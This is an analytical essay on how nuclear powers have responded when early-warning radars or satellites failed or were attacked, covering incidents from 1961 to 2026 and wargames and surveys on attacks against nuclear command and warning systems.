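American commanders lost contact with their warning radars for about four minutes during the Berlin crisis of 1961. *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962), an article in the Washington Star, is the most detailed account from the time. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the US nuclear bombers, had its underground headquarters near Omaha, Nebraska. At five in the morning, lights on a signal board there indicated that something was wrong with the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), the radar stations that watched for Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. SAC officers thought a Soviet attack might well begin with the destruction of those stations. They tried to check with Air Defense Command in Colorado Springs, but the lines to it were dead too.

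The signals meant either an attack or an equipment fault, and both seemed unlikely. Intelligence agencies had reported no Soviet preparations for a strike, and believed that the Soviet Union had only enough missiles and bombers to wound the United States and bring about its own destruction. An equipment fault seemed unlikely because SAC had several duplicate circuits, which in theory could not all fail at once. A missile could land within 15 minutes of crossing the Arctic, so General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, did not wait for an explanation. He ordered all bombers on alert, which were already loaded with hydrogen bombs, to taxi to their runways and prepare to take off.

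The lines came back after slightly more than four minutes, and it was soon clear that the radars were unharmed. Power let the bombers continue to the runways as a precaution. Half of SAC's bombers were ready for take-off twelve and a half minutes after his order, about eight minutes after the alarm had ended. He then returned them to routine alert. Investigators found that the backup lines all ran through a single point, where the fault had occurred. The Pentagon kept the incident secret for about four months, partly so that SAC could correct the flaw before an enemy learned of it.

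Later accounts disagree about what caused the failure and how SAC learned that there had been no attack. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, blames an AT&T switch in Colorado and says SAC found out through a US bomber that was in direct contact with one of the radar stations. Disaster-Wise (2014), a blog, blames a telephone technician's error at a microwave relay and says SAC found out by short-wave radio. Fryklund mentions neither the bomber nor the radio. It is therefore unclear whether officers confirmed through another channel that the radars had survived, or learned it only when the lines came back. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation dates the failure to the night of 24 November and counts three radar stations, while Fryklund counted two.

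Power had more reason to suspect a nuclear attack than a commander who lost a dual-use satellite would have today. The radars had little value in a conventional war, so an enemy would have had few reasons to destroy them except to prepare a nuclear attack. The sabotage of microwave towers in May 1961 may also have made an attack seem more plausible. Disaster-Wise describes this sabotage and notes that most analysts expected a first strike to begin with sabotage.

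Power could also respond without committing to an attack. Fryklund reports that the bombers would have turned back even after take-off unless they received a further order to attack, and that leaders would have had at least two hours to investigate before giving that order. A president deciding whether to launch ICBMs before they are destroyed has only minutes, and cannot recall them after launch.

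### The solar storm of May 1967

On 23 May 1967, radio noise from the Sun interfered with the same warning radar system, and American officers mistook it for Soviet jamming. The main reconstruction, *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* (Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues, 2016), combines solar measurements from the time with later Air Force histories and the memories of people involved, including some of its authors.

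A warning radar sends out radio pulses and detects their faint echoes. The BMEWS radars, by then in Alaska, Greenland and Yorkshire, worked at 440 megahertz. That afternoon, by North American time, a group of sunspots produced three large flares and one of the strongest bursts of solar radio noise ever recorded. No observatory was monitoring the Sun at exactly 440 megahertz, but instruments at 606 megahertz measured what was then the largest burst on record. Knipp and colleagues think it virtually certain that the noise at the radars' frequency was also extremely strong. The Sun was low in the sky and in view of all three stations, and the Greenland radar was particularly well aligned with it, so the noise could drown out any echoes.

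Commanders regarded full-scale jamming of their warning sensors as a potential act of war. They had also accepted a major radar upgrade as fully operational only eight days earlier. SAC prepared bombers for take-off but did not launch them. According to Earth Magazine's *Space weather forecasters avert war*, the exact scale of the alert is unknown because there are no detailed accounts of what each SAC base did. Some crews seem to have reached the runway.

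A small team of Air Force solar forecasters at NORAD's command centre in Cheyenne Mountain corrected the mistake, using reports from solar observatories to persuade senior NORAD officers that the Sun was a likely cause. Al Buckles, SAC's emergency action controller that day, told National Geographic that it took about ten minutes to establish a natural cause. Knipp told CBS News that the forecasters were still making their case while SAC was readying more aircraft, and that the two commands' messages apparently crossed at the Pentagon on their way to the president.

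The forecasting centre had opened only in the autumn of 1965, with one forecaster and one observer, and had moved into the mountain to be near decision-makers. If the same burst had come three years earlier, NORAD would have had no such team. Radar crews had made the same mistake during the Second World War, when they took solar noise for enemy jamming. The problem recurred in July 2002, when another solar burst led a NORAD radar to report several incoming objects that did not exist.

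How close the 1967 storm came to causing a war is less certain. Knipp and colleagues suggest that the forecasters may have prevented a catastrophe, partly because the storm was also disrupting the radio links that SAC would have used to recall its aircraft. They write that SAC crews were trained to complete their mission unless they received a clear recall order. But Fryklund had reported in 1962 that bombers would turn back unless they received a clear order to proceed. If that was still the rule in 1967, a radio blackout would have made an accidental bombing raid less likely. Even so, Soviet leaders might have been alarmed by a mass take-off of nuclear bombers, and could not have known what orders the crews had.

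There is also less evidence for the alert than for the storm. Air Force documents from the early 1980s confirm a "near incident" in which agencies outside the weather service made uninformed decisions, but do not describe what those agencies did. Knipp and colleagues rely heavily on recollections, and on online tributes to the late commander of the forecasting unit, for their account of the bombers. Several of the authors are retired members of the Air Weather Service, the forecasters' own service, and may be inclined to emphasise its role. But Buckles, who served at SAC, supports their main point, that officers at first had to consider whether the interference was cover for a nuclear attack.

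### The dazzled satellites of 1975

The incident most like an attack on satellites occurred in the autumn of 1975, when intense infrared light from the Soviet Union dazzled American early-warning satellites. American officials considered whether the Soviet Union was testing a laser on the satellites. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld later attributed the light to fires along broken natural gas pipelines.

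A large fire and a laser can both overwhelm an infrared sensor. The United States also had few early-warning satellites at the time. According to the National Security Archive (2013), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the first DSP satellite failed to reach its proper orbit in 1970, and later launches brought the constellation to three. Trouble with the satellite that watched Soviet missile fields would have mattered much more than the loss of one satellite today.

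Officials who had read US assessments of Soviet threats to satellites had reason to suspect a laser weapon when a sensor was dazzled. The Space Review describes a mid-1970s US study that listed a "probable high power ground-based laser" among those threats and judged that it might already be in operation.

There is no public record of a nuclear alert over the dazzling. The two countries were at peace and relations were comparatively good, so U.S. officials could take weeks to investigate. They would have had far less time if the same light had appeared during a war in Europe. The public explanation relies largely on the Pentagon's account, and outsiders cannot check whether fires explain everything the satellites recorded without the sensor data.

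### Russia without warning satellites

Russia had no working early-warning satellites for most of 2015. The old system, Oko-1, had used satellites in geostationary and highly elliptical orbits. Its last geostationary satellite, Cosmos-2479, stopped sending signals in April 2014, according to Space Daily's *Russia loses its last early warning satellite* (2014). The two remaining satellites, in elliptical orbits, could work for only a few hours a day, and both failed in early January 2015, according to a TASS report citing the newspaper Kommersant.

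Russia's replacement warning satellites were years late. In 2007 Russia expected to launch the first one in 2009. In June 2015, The Moscow Times (2015) reported a further delay, from July to November. The first Tundra satellite launched on 17 November 2015, ending about ten months without any satellite warning. Continuous coverage took longer because it requires about four satellites.

The 2015 gap in Russia's satellite warning came at a tense time. Russia had annexed Crimea in March 2014, and fighting had followed in eastern Ukraine. Yet nothing in the public record suggests that Russia changed its nuclear posture because of the gap. This is some evidence that the loss of warning satellites is not enough by itself to make leaders use nuclear weapons.

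Pavel Podvig, who runs the Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2015) project, called it "a loss, but not a dramatic one" in February that year. He considered the satellites useful to Russia's warning system but not crucial. He explained that the Soviet Union had arranged for a system that detected nuclear explosions on its own territory to provide a second source of confirmation, independent of satellites and radars. Russia also still had its radars.

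The gap in Russia's satellite warning is good evidence that a nuclear power can tolerate losing such warning, but much weaker evidence that it would tolerate losing it to an attack. Russian officials knew that their satellites were old and had watched them fail one by one over many months. They had no reason to suspect that anyone had disabled the satellites, or to wonder what an enemy was about to do next. Satellites wearing out in peacetime were unlikely to lead to misinterpreted warning or crisis instability.

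Russia may have come close to a second gap in satellite warning ten years later, while fighting in Ukraine. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025) counted three working Tundra satellites in March 2025, after a fourth had apparently stopped operating the previous autumn. By late December, Podvig thought only one of the six launched still worked, according to NV's *Russia loses most of its missile-warning satellite group* (2025). United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that he based this on missed orbit corrections. One satellite had made none since March, a second seemed to have failed after July, and even the one he thought still worked had skipped a correction expected around November.

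But the project's own survey listed four satellites that may have been working in January 2026, so the second gap may never have occurred. Because of this uncertainty, US planners in a crisis might disable Russia's last working satellite while thinking it was one of several.

### Ukrainian drones and Russia's radars

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked two Russian stations that warn of nuclear missiles. The first was at Armavir in southern Russia, where two large Voronezh-DM radars face different directions. Reports place the attack on 22 or 23 May. A satellite image taken on 23 May shows significant damage to the building of the south-west-facing radar and debris around it, according to The War Zone, a military news site. *GUR drones damaged Russian strategic radars “Voronezh-M” and “Voronezh-DM”*, by Andreikovets, dates the second attack, on a Voronezh-M radar much further from Ukraine,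 to 27 May and attributes both attacks to Ukrainian military intelligence. The public evidence of damage is much stronger for Armavir than for the second station.

The War Zone described the Armavir attack as apparently the first of its kind, because the target was part of Russia's general strategic defence. In a passage reposted in Salisbury CND's *Ukraine attack on Russian early warning radar a big deal*, it explained that radar antennas are delicate, so even limited damage could put one out of action for a long time. The War Zone also warned that Russia might find it harder to dismiss false alarms if it lost overlapping radar coverage, and that the attack might meet the conditions for nuclear use in Russia's 2020 doctrine.

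The loss was more limited than these concerns might suggest. RFE/RL lists Crimea, the Balkans, the eastern Mediterranean and the Persian Gulf among the areas the station covers. The damaged radar faced south-west, away from the route American land-based missiles would take over the Arctic, and the radars covering that route were untouched. Russia could have lost some warning of submarine-launched missiles from the Mediterranean, particularly if its satellites were not watching the area.

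Analysts disagreed about why Ukraine would want to hit the station. One suggestion was that the radar could detect launches of ATACMS, the American ballistic missiles that Ukraine was firing at targets in Crimea. Podvig doubted that it was much use for this. In a post quoted by Charter97's *Ukraine Breaks Through Russia's Nuclear ‘Shield’*, he calculated that at a distance of about 500 kilometres the radar cannot detect anything below an altitude of roughly 20 kilometres. He added that, as part of the warning system, it might not be connected to Russian air defences. The radar might still have detected a missile near the top of its path, but too little is public to say whether anyone would have received the data in time to use it.

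If Podvig is right, the attack on Armavir had little conventional value. That makes it more worrying, because Russian officials who saw no conventional motive might have suspected that Ukraine was weakening the warning system on Washington's behalf. A US official quoted by the Arms Control Association warned that damage to the radars could harm strategic stability between Russia and the United States. At the time, the White House was considering whether to let Ukraine fire American weapons into Russia, and it soon allowed strikes on forces attacking across the border.

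Russian government agencies did not comment on the Armavir attack at first, according to Charter97, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. When President Putin revised the nuclear doctrine that November, he did not name warning radars or describe how Russia would respond to another attack on them. This suggests that Moscow did not regard the attacks as a serious threat to its ability to retaliate, though it may also have preferred to keep its position vague.

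### The radar in Qatar

Iran attacked an American-made early-warning radar in Qatar on 28 February 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel. The radar, an AN/FPS-132, is the type that the United States uses to warn itself of nuclear attack. The Aviationist (2026) describes the Qatari radar as part of the wider network that warns of missiles in the Gulf.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed a US early-warning radar in Qatar, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran claims it destroyed US missile tracking radar in Qatar*. Less has been confirmed. Qatari ministries said that a drone had targeted an early-warning radar and that two ballistic missiles had hit Al Udeid, the large air base used by US forces, according to War Defence News' *Iran Claims Destruction of AN/FPS-132 Radar in Qatar* (2026). They also said that air defences had intercepted 65 missiles and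 12 drones. Iran said a missile had hit the radar, but Ynetnews cites assessments that an attack drone was more likely.

Satellite images confirm that the radar was damaged, but the public evidence does not establish that it was destroyed. The images show debris from one of its three panels on the roof of the main building, and traces of water from firefighting, according to Militarnyi's *Iran Damages U.S. Strategic AN/FPS-132 Radar in Qatar*. The other two panels may have kept working if the equipment inside survived. After Al Jazeera published ground-level photographs in April, one online analyst suggested that the damage was worse than the satellite images had indicated. The Aviationist cautions that the photographs do not show the full extent of the damage.

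Iran had a clear conventional reason to attack the radar, which could detect the missiles Iran was firing at bases and cities around the Gulf. A drone that disabled one panel might help later missiles get through. Acton gives the same motive for a Russian attack on American warning satellites. Iran was also attacking many other targets. Small Wars Journal's *The American Military Base* (2026) cites a Washington Post review of satellite imagery that found at least 228 damaged structures or systems at 15 US facilities in the Middle East, including fuel depots, barracks, aircraft, communications equipment and radars. An officer reading that list would see a campaign against American bases in which a warning radar was one of many targets.

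The attack arguably fell within the American nuclear threat of 2018, which covered allied as well as US warning systems. Yet there is no public sign that Washington considered a nuclear response or treated the damage as anything but part of a conventional war. This is probably because Iran had no nuclear weapons, so American officials did not have to fear an Iranian nuclear strike. The United States also still had its satellites, and the radar's position made it far more useful for watching Iran than for watching Russian or Chinese missiles headed for North America.

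### How much the cases can prove

The attacks in Russia and Qatar show that damage to a nuclear warning sensor does not automatically lead to nuclear use, but they offer little evidence about a war between nuclear powers. It was practically certain beforehand that neither Ukraine nor Iran was planning a nuclear strike, and a damaged radar could do little to change that. To fear a nuclear strike, Russia would have had to suspect the United States, and the United States would have had to suspect a third country that was taking advantage of the war. The shot-down aircraft and the Gulf War that Kroenig and Massa cite are limited as evidence for the same reason.

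The 1961 and 1967 cases come closer in one respect, because the suspected attacker could have launched a nuclear strike. In both, American officers considered the worst explanation and readied nuclear bombers within minutes. This supports Acton's expectation that alerts are a more likely response than nuclear use. But no attack had occurred, so officers could end the alarm by finding a broken circuit or a solar flare. If Russia had disabled a satellite, investigation would only confirm that Russia was responsible, and officials would still have to judge why it had done so, a judgement that none of the accident cases tested.

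The alerts of 1961 and 1967 could have ended peacefully even if the danger was great. If each had carried a one-in-ten chance of nuclear war, there would still have been an 81 per cent chance that both ended peacefully. With an even chance of war in each, the figure would have been 25 per cent. The historical record is also biased towards peaceful endings, since a case that ended in full-scale nuclear war would probably have left few people to study it.

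Chatham House, the London think tank, similarly observes that nuclear-armed states tend to regard the period since 1945 as proof that deterrence works, despite a series of close calls. Defenders of these states can answer that a close call also shows the safeguards working. The Pentagon took that view in 1962, when it told Fryklund that any one of several layers of checks would have stopped an accidental attack. Both readings fit the events of 1961. The lines came back and the bombers stayed on the ground, but SAC had believed that its backup lines could not all fail together, and it learned otherwise during the most serious crisis in years.

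Secrecy also makes the record harder to interpret. The Pentagon disclosed the 1961 failure after four months, when it had fixed the fault and could report a success. A detailed public account of the 1967 alert appeared only after 49 years. Russians learned of the gap in their satellite coverage from a newspaper that cited unnamed sources, while the space forces declined to comment. No comparable account exists of how Soviet or Chinese officers behaved when their sensors failed, though those sensors must have failed many times. Governments may have hidden the most alarming incidents, in which case the known ones understate the danger. But routine outages that officers recognised at once and repaired are also unlikely to have become public, and leaving them out makes a typical loss of warning look more dangerous than it is.

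## Wargames and surveys

Researchers have no real attack on warning satellites to study, so they have asked people to imagine wars in which something similar happens. In a wargame, players act as a government and decide how to respond to an invented crisis. In a survey experiment, respondents read different versions of the same story, and researchers compare the answers to find out which details matter. Both methods let researchers ask people for their reasons soon after they decide, whereas the officers involved in the 1967 alert mostly gave theirs decades later.

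### A game about cyber attacks on nuclear command

The largest of these games was about cyber weapons and did not involve satellites. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, reported the choices of 580 players in 115 teams. They ran the game 12 times, at places including the US Naval War College, Stanford University, Norway and Argentina, and online. About 71 per cent of the players were American. More than half were senior professionals with at least 15 years' experience, but only 16 per cent claimed nuclear expertise.

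Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State", a nuclear power in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour, "Other State", over a border region. In the first scenario, Other State stirred up an uprising in the region, declared the region under its own rule and threatened to defend it with nuclear weapons if necessary. In the second, Other State invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first. For each scenario, the teams wrote a plan, choosing from 16 possible actions, and each player then filled in a survey.

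The researchers randomly assigned teams to have an "exploit", a "vulnerability", both, or neither. The exploit was a cyber weapon that would probably cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons, though nobody knew for how long. The vulnerability meant that, according to intelligence reports, Other State had the same weapon for use against Our State's NC3. The handouts described the two in nearly identical words, with the same uncertainties.

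None of the teams with only a vulnerability fired, though they should have been the quickest to do so if fear of losing control of nuclear weapons leads to pre-emption.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Use of the exploit, second scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
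| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 81 per cent of teams put their nuclear forces on alert and 9 per cent used nuclear weapons. Almost 90 per cent of the teams with an exploit put their forces on alert, and the teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so.

These percentages represent very few teams. If the researchers divided the 115 teams evenly, each condition had about 29 in the first scenario and fewer in the second, because some groups played only the first. About six teams with only an exploit would then have used nuclear weapons, compared with about three with both, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The difference between teams with and without an exploit is less likely to be due to chance. If exploits had no effect, the probability that every team that used nuclear weapons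 had an exploit would be under 1 per cent.

The absence of nuclear use among vulnerable teams does not rule out a serious risk. If each such team had a 5% chance of using nuclear weapons, which would be an enormous risk in a real war, all 28 teams in a group would still refrain about a quarter of the time.

### Why vulnerable teams held back, and what some did instead

Vulnerable players held back mainly because they doubted that their own weapons would work. In teams with a vulnerability and no exploit, 60 per cent of players in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said that the vulnerability had made them more cautious about nuclear use. One team wrote that it had to avoid nuclear war because Other State could reach its command system and it could not reach Other State's. A government unsure whether its orders will get through has little reason to start a nuclear exchange, and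 Kroenig and Massa make a similar argument against "use it or lose it".

This reason for restraint might not apply to a country that had lost only its warning satellites. Its missiles and its communication links to them would still work, so its leaders would have no new reason to doubt that they could fire.

Many vulnerable teams also tried to make sure that they could retaliate even if their command system failed, by predelegating authority to lower commanders or by automating the launch. This was sensible from a team's point of view, because the enemy would gain less by cutting a link if it knew that retaliation no longer depended on it. Some teams therefore planned to announce the change. One wanted to declare that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate on its own authority if Our State suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

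Another team, which had both an exploit and a vulnerability, went further in the first scenario, before any invasion. It authorised lower commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3. Such an order would be especially dangerous for a country with dual-use satellites. If an enemy disabled a communication satellite to disrupt conventional forces, it would meet the condition for nuclear retaliation. The decision to fire would then lie with an officer who might know only that the link had failed.

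The same worry made leaders cautious about starting a nuclear war, but it also led them to give up some of their control over the weapons so that the enemy would be sure of retaliation. Schneider and colleagues consider this a route to accidental or inadvertent nuclear use, which matches Acton's concern about predelegation.

### Why the exploit made teams bolder

In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans for counterforce, meaning attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces or the systems that control them. All but four of those plans included a cyber attack on Other State's NC3, and 19 of them combined it with other kinds of attack, such as air strikes. Players often described the cyber attack as less escalatory because it was covert. More than 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their second plan, although nothing in their briefing suggested that they had one.

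Schneider and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. Players read almost the same description of the weapon twice, but they tended to trust it when it was theirs and discount it when it was the enemy's.

For satellites, the result is most relevant to the first step in Acton's chain of escalation, the decision to attack. The players deliberately attacked a nuclear command system while its owner was considering nuclear use, and most of them seem to have thought the risk acceptable. A commander who believed that a cyber operation against a satellite's ground station would stay hidden might also accept the risk. But the exploit offered a much greater advantage than blinding a satellite would, so an attack on warning satellites would probably be less tempting than the attack in the game.

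The teams' reasons for using the exploit also lend some support to the damage-limitation window. Most players given the exploit used it, and the reason they gave most often was to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack. The handout had warned them that their access might not last. But they had also been told that the exploit would probably work. Schneider and colleagues deliberately described a worst case, and they consider such a weapon unlikely to exist unless a country has a highly centralised command system with few backups.

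Fear of retaliation in kind restrained some teams. In the first scenario, teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability used the exploit about half as often as teams with only an exploit. One team left Other State's command system alone to avoid unintended effects. In the second scenario, this restraint had almost disappeared.

The game did not test the effects of losing warning satellites. The vulnerability threatened the ability to launch, and no team lost a satellite, a radar or any information about incoming missiles. Misinterpreted warning also requires the attacked state to be unsure of its enemy's intentions, but these teams already knew that Other State was considering a nuclear first strike. No one played Other State, so teams that attacked its NC3 never saw it disperse missiles in response. Teams that predelegated authority also never received a false alarm. The results describe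 the teams' first moves, while much of Acton's argument is about what each side does after the other has reacted.

### A warning satellite with an unexplained fault

An earlier and much smaller exercise did put a warning satellite at risk, with opponents who could respond. The Secure World Foundation and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held it on 9 and 10 November 2016. The Secure World Foundation's *Space Crisis Dynamics and Uncertainty Tabletop Exercise* (2017) records every move, and CSIS's *Escalation and Deterrence in the Second Space Age* (Harrison, Cooper and colleagues, 2017) analyses the results.

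Eighteen people from government, industry and academia played four fictional countries. Yellow resembled the United States, with worldwide alliances and nuclear forces ready to launch on warning. Blue was a strong regional power with a small nuclear arsenal meant for retaliation. Orange was Yellow's ally, and Red was a small country without nuclear weapons. The organisers used fixed probabilities to decide whether each action succeeded.

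The first scenario, a dispute over islands, gave Blue the motive that Acton attributes to Russia. Blue had put conventional ballistic missiles on alert, and it knew that the missile defences on Orange's ships relied on two of Yellow's warning satellites. Blue could have tried to destroy such satellites, with a 90 per cent chance of success, but it left them alone. It instead jammed communication satellites, dazzled imaging satellites, and attacked Orange's forces on the island from the air. The Blue players said they had hesitated to attack satellites because they thought a conflict in space would be hard to stop. But Blue never fired its ballistic missiles, so it had no pressing need to weaken the defences against them.

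In the second scenario, Blue and Orange were close to war after a terrorist attack. Blue sent a small inspection satellite to examine a Yellow satellite that provided both missile warning and battlefield intelligence. As it arrived, interference began on both satellites' control links. Blue and Yellow each knew only about the interference with their own satellite, so each had grounds to suspect the other. Yellow also had intelligence that Blue might be preparing to strike Yellow's satellites.

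Blue's players defused the situation in their first move by pulling the inspection satellites back to a safe distance. They said afterwards that they had feared a collision, largely because the Yellow satellite was linked to nuclear warning. Blue raised the alert level of its conventional forces but not its nuclear forces. Yellow demanded that Blue stop operating near its satellites, and its cyber attacks on Blue's space-tracking sites and non-nuclear command sites failed.

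Orange later sent special forces to destroy the ground stations that Blue used to track and control its inspection satellites, although Yellow had asked it not to attack. Blue then held its annual nuclear command exercise as part of its effort to deter Yellow. The Secure World Foundation records no nuclear alert by either side.

This is modest evidence for Kroenig and Massa's suggestion that fear of escalation can deter attacks on such satellites. Blue could still reverse course because it had damaged nothing and could message Yellow privately. A country that had already destroyed the satellite could not have made a comparable offer.

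The third scenario came closest to a nuclear response. During a proxy war, Red tried and failed to use a cyber attack to push several of Yellow's protected communication satellites out of their orbits. These satellites also carried nuclear orders. Yellow's players said afterwards that if the attack had succeeded, they would have treated it as a threat to their nuclear deterrent and put their nuclear weapons on high alert. They would probably have done the same if Red had attacked ordinary communication satellites, because Red could have used the same method against the protected ones.

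Yellow's players were concerned about losing the ability to deter, presumably against Blue. They cannot have feared a nuclear strike from Red, which had no nuclear weapons. Their answer also suggests that an attack on a satellite with no nuclear role could lead to a nuclear alert, though what players say they would have done is less reliable evidence than what players do when they have to decide.

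Harrison and colleagues found that attackers and victims judged the same kind of attack differently. Attackers considered jamming mild because it was reversible, but some victims found it as threatening as permanent damage, since a satellite that had failed once could fail again at any point in the conflict. All the teams regarded attacks on satellites that supported nuclear missions as highly escalatory, but attackers said they could not clearly identify those satellites. The organisers had expected this distinction to matter more than it did. They suggest that the teams may have been reluctant to destroy satellites because most of the players were space specialists, and they warn against drawing broad conclusions from one exercise.

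### Threatening nuclear satellites on purpose

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a Washington non-profit, ran a game in which the players chose to put nuclear command satellites in danger. Sokolski (2022), who heads the centre, describes three teams, one for the United States, one for China, and one for Japan and other American allies in the region. The players included current and former officials, outside experts and junior government staff. They made three moves over two weeks, in a scenario set in 2027 and 2029 as China prepared to restrict trade with Taiwan.

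In the first move, the China team placed ten satellites capable of close approaches within reach of American nuclear command satellites. It wanted to deter the United States while keeping some ability to deny hostile intent. Several of its members preferred to threaten GPS satellites, which they considered less provocative, but the team went on to threaten specific satellites that the United States would need in order to honour its nuclear guarantees to its allies.

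The American team reacted harshly. It moved satellites into place as escorts and sent up the X-37B, an uncrewed military spaceplane, which put comparable Chinese satellites at risk. Within one move, each side was threatening the other's nuclear command system.

Unlike the attackers in Acton's theory, the China team deliberately raised the nuclear stakes, hoping to frighten Japan and the United States away from Taiwan. An opponent in that situation would be right to see a nuclear message but could still misjudge how far the sender was prepared to go.

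The game was replayed from 2029 with more satellites on both sides. China jammed Japanese naval communications and aimed lasers at Japanese observation satellites. Then a Japanese radar satellite began to fall out of orbit, and neither the American nor the allied team could find out why. Both teams discussed striking targets on Earth but did not agree on any, for fear of escalation. By the end, China was placing 108 spacecraft near American and allied satellites. Sokolski reports no nuclear use and does not say whether the threatened satellites included any warning satellites.

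### Nuclear weapons in orbit

Two later sets of workshops began with more extreme events. In May 2025 the American Foreign Policy Council, another Washington think tank, brought together former officials from the National Security Council, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the military space commands, along with people from the satellite industry. Military Times reports that they tested three draft plans against four scenarios. The council published the results in April 2026.

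In the first scenario, the United States suspected that a Russian satellite carried a nuclear weapon. The participants found American sensors too weak to confirm it and saw a high risk of escalating too early. In the second, Russia announced that it had such a weapon and made demands, and the participants found few ways to respond. The third scenario involved a detonation in low orbit, and the fourth involved a Chinese demonstration detonation in geostationary orbit during a crisis over Taiwan. The participants knew of no existing way to recover from either detonation.

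The council's summary of *Space Nuclear Weapons Analysis* emphasises disrupted communications and navigation. Neither it nor Military Times reports how participants would have judged the loss of missile warning. The first scenario is more useful here because it suggests that officials could feel pressure to act on a suspicion about a satellite before any attack had occurred.

*Space Superiority Through the Spectrum of Conflict* (Galbreath, Reeves and Pumroy, 2026) describes a two-day workshop held in January 2026 by the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, which belongs to the Air & Space Forces Association. More than 50 people from the military, government, industry, universities and allied forces worked in four teams, each responsible for a region. The organisers presented five sets of incidents and asked the teams how serious each was and how the United States should respond.

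According to Small Wars Journal's *How to Earn Space Superiority* (2026), the incidents covered an imagined 180 days. They began with China capturing a satellite as a show of force and ended with a nuclear explosion in low orbit that nobody could attribute. The team responsible for North America never learned who was behind any of its incidents.

Participants disagreed about whether some incidents had crossed a threshold of armed conflict. They thought good decisions required knowing who was responsible and whether the attacker had intended the result. US procedures for satellite outages do not resolve the question of intent. Participants also judged actions by Russia, China and Iran to be more hostile when they considered them together. This could make misinterpreted warning more likely, because officials who saw the three countries' actions as one campaign might read a limited Chinese attack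 on a satellite as part of something much larger.

Galbreath and colleagues say they varied the type of mission attacked, among other things, but their summary does not name missile warning. They conclude that the United States needs more weapons to use against satellites, partly because a president with few options might choose an excessive one. All three are retired Air Force or Space Force colonels. The exercise did not test whether having more weapons would make an opponent more nervous.

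| Exercise | Players | Crisis | How far it went | Was nuclear warning at stake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure World Foundation and CSIS, 2016 | 18, from government, industry and academia | Island dispute, border crisis and proxy war | Yellow destroyed two Blue imaging satellites by collision | Yes, in the border crisis |
| Nonproliferation Policy Education Center | Officials, experts and junior staff | Chinese pressure on Taiwan in 2027 and 2029 | Jamming, lasers and mutual threats to nuclear command satellites | Nuclear command was; warning unclear |
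| American Foreign Policy Council, 2025 | Former officials and satellite industry | Russian or Chinese nuclear weapon in orbit | Nuclear explosions in the organisers' script | Unclear |
| Mitchell Institute, 2026 | More than 50, including allied forces | Incidents over 180 days | Nuclear explosion in the organisers' script | Unclear |

### Surveys on retaliation

Public opinion could also push a government to retaliate for an attack on a satellite, or discourage it from doing so. In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) asked members of the public whether they would support retaliation for various attacks. The attacks differed in whether they were cyber or physical, how much damage they did, how long it took to identify the attacker, and how certain the identification was.

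The last two features, which Hedgecock and Sukin call covertness, mattered most. Respondents were less willing to retaliate against both physical and cyber attacks when identification came late or remained uncertain. The scale of the damage made no detectable difference, because support for retaliation was high throughout. By contrast, a 2019 survey by Kreps and Schneider, which Hedgecock and Sukin cite, found people less willing to retaliate for a cyber attack than for a physical attack with the same effects. Covertness may explain part of that difference, since cyber attacks are usually harder to trace.

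Applied to satellites, the finding suggests that a missile strike on a warning satellite would produce stronger calls for revenge than a cyber operation like the one against Viasat, which took weeks to attribute publicly. Participants in the Mitchell workshop feared that poor attribution would cause unintended escalation, but they and the finding could both be right. Retaliation is punishment for something that has already happened, and people hesitate to punish a suspect who may be innocent. Misinterpreted warning concerns a nuclear strike that may be coming, and uncertainty about who blinded the satellites does not make that strike less likely.

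Hedgecock and Sukin did not vary whether the target served nuclear forces, conventional forces or both. An experiment that did so could test Acton's argument fairly directly. Respondents would read that an enemy had disabled a satellite during a conventional war, then estimate the chance that a nuclear strike was coming. Some would be told that the satellite was used only for nuclear warning, and others that it also helped to intercept conventional missiles. Based on the calculations for the hypothetical wars described earlier, the second group's estimates should be much lower. If they were just as high as the first group's, that would be evidence of the misreading that Acton fears.

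### From players to presidents

A wargame cannot measure the probability of nuclear war. In one condition, 21 per cent of teams used nuclear weapons, but that figure depended on the briefing, the list of options and the players, and a different invasion scenario might have doubled it or reduced it to zero. Comparisons between randomly assigned teams are more reliable because every team shared the same artificial setting. The finding that an exploit made players bolder is therefore more likely to hold for real governments than any of the percentages.

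Games are also good at showing that a course of action can seem reasonable to the people considering it. In Schneider's game, at least one team ordered nuclear retaliation for an attack on its command system, in a session of about three hours, with the aim of making war less likely. Before the game, a sceptic could have said that no sane cabinet would do this. Similarly, in 2016 the Yellow team decided to steer two of its own blinded satellites into Blue's, and the players admitted that they had not fully considered the debris.

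It is hard to say whether the artificial setting makes players more or less willing to use nuclear weapons. They know that nobody will die, so they may try out a nuclear strike that they would never order in reality. They also risk nothing by holding back, while a real president who waits may be risking millions of lives. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Schneider and colleagues quote, recalled that players in some games came to treat the crisis as if it could be real. Even so, a three-hour game in a seminar room cannot reproduce the strain of several sleepless days of war.

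The way groups decide may matter more. In one of Schneider's teams, the other players impeached their head of state for pushing to use nuclear weapons. A US president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's consent, so a game played by committees may understate the danger from one frightened or reckless leader. The players' nationality is also a problem, because the China team's moves in Sokolski's game reflect what specialists consulted by a Washington think tank expect China to do, which may differ from what Chinese leaders would do.

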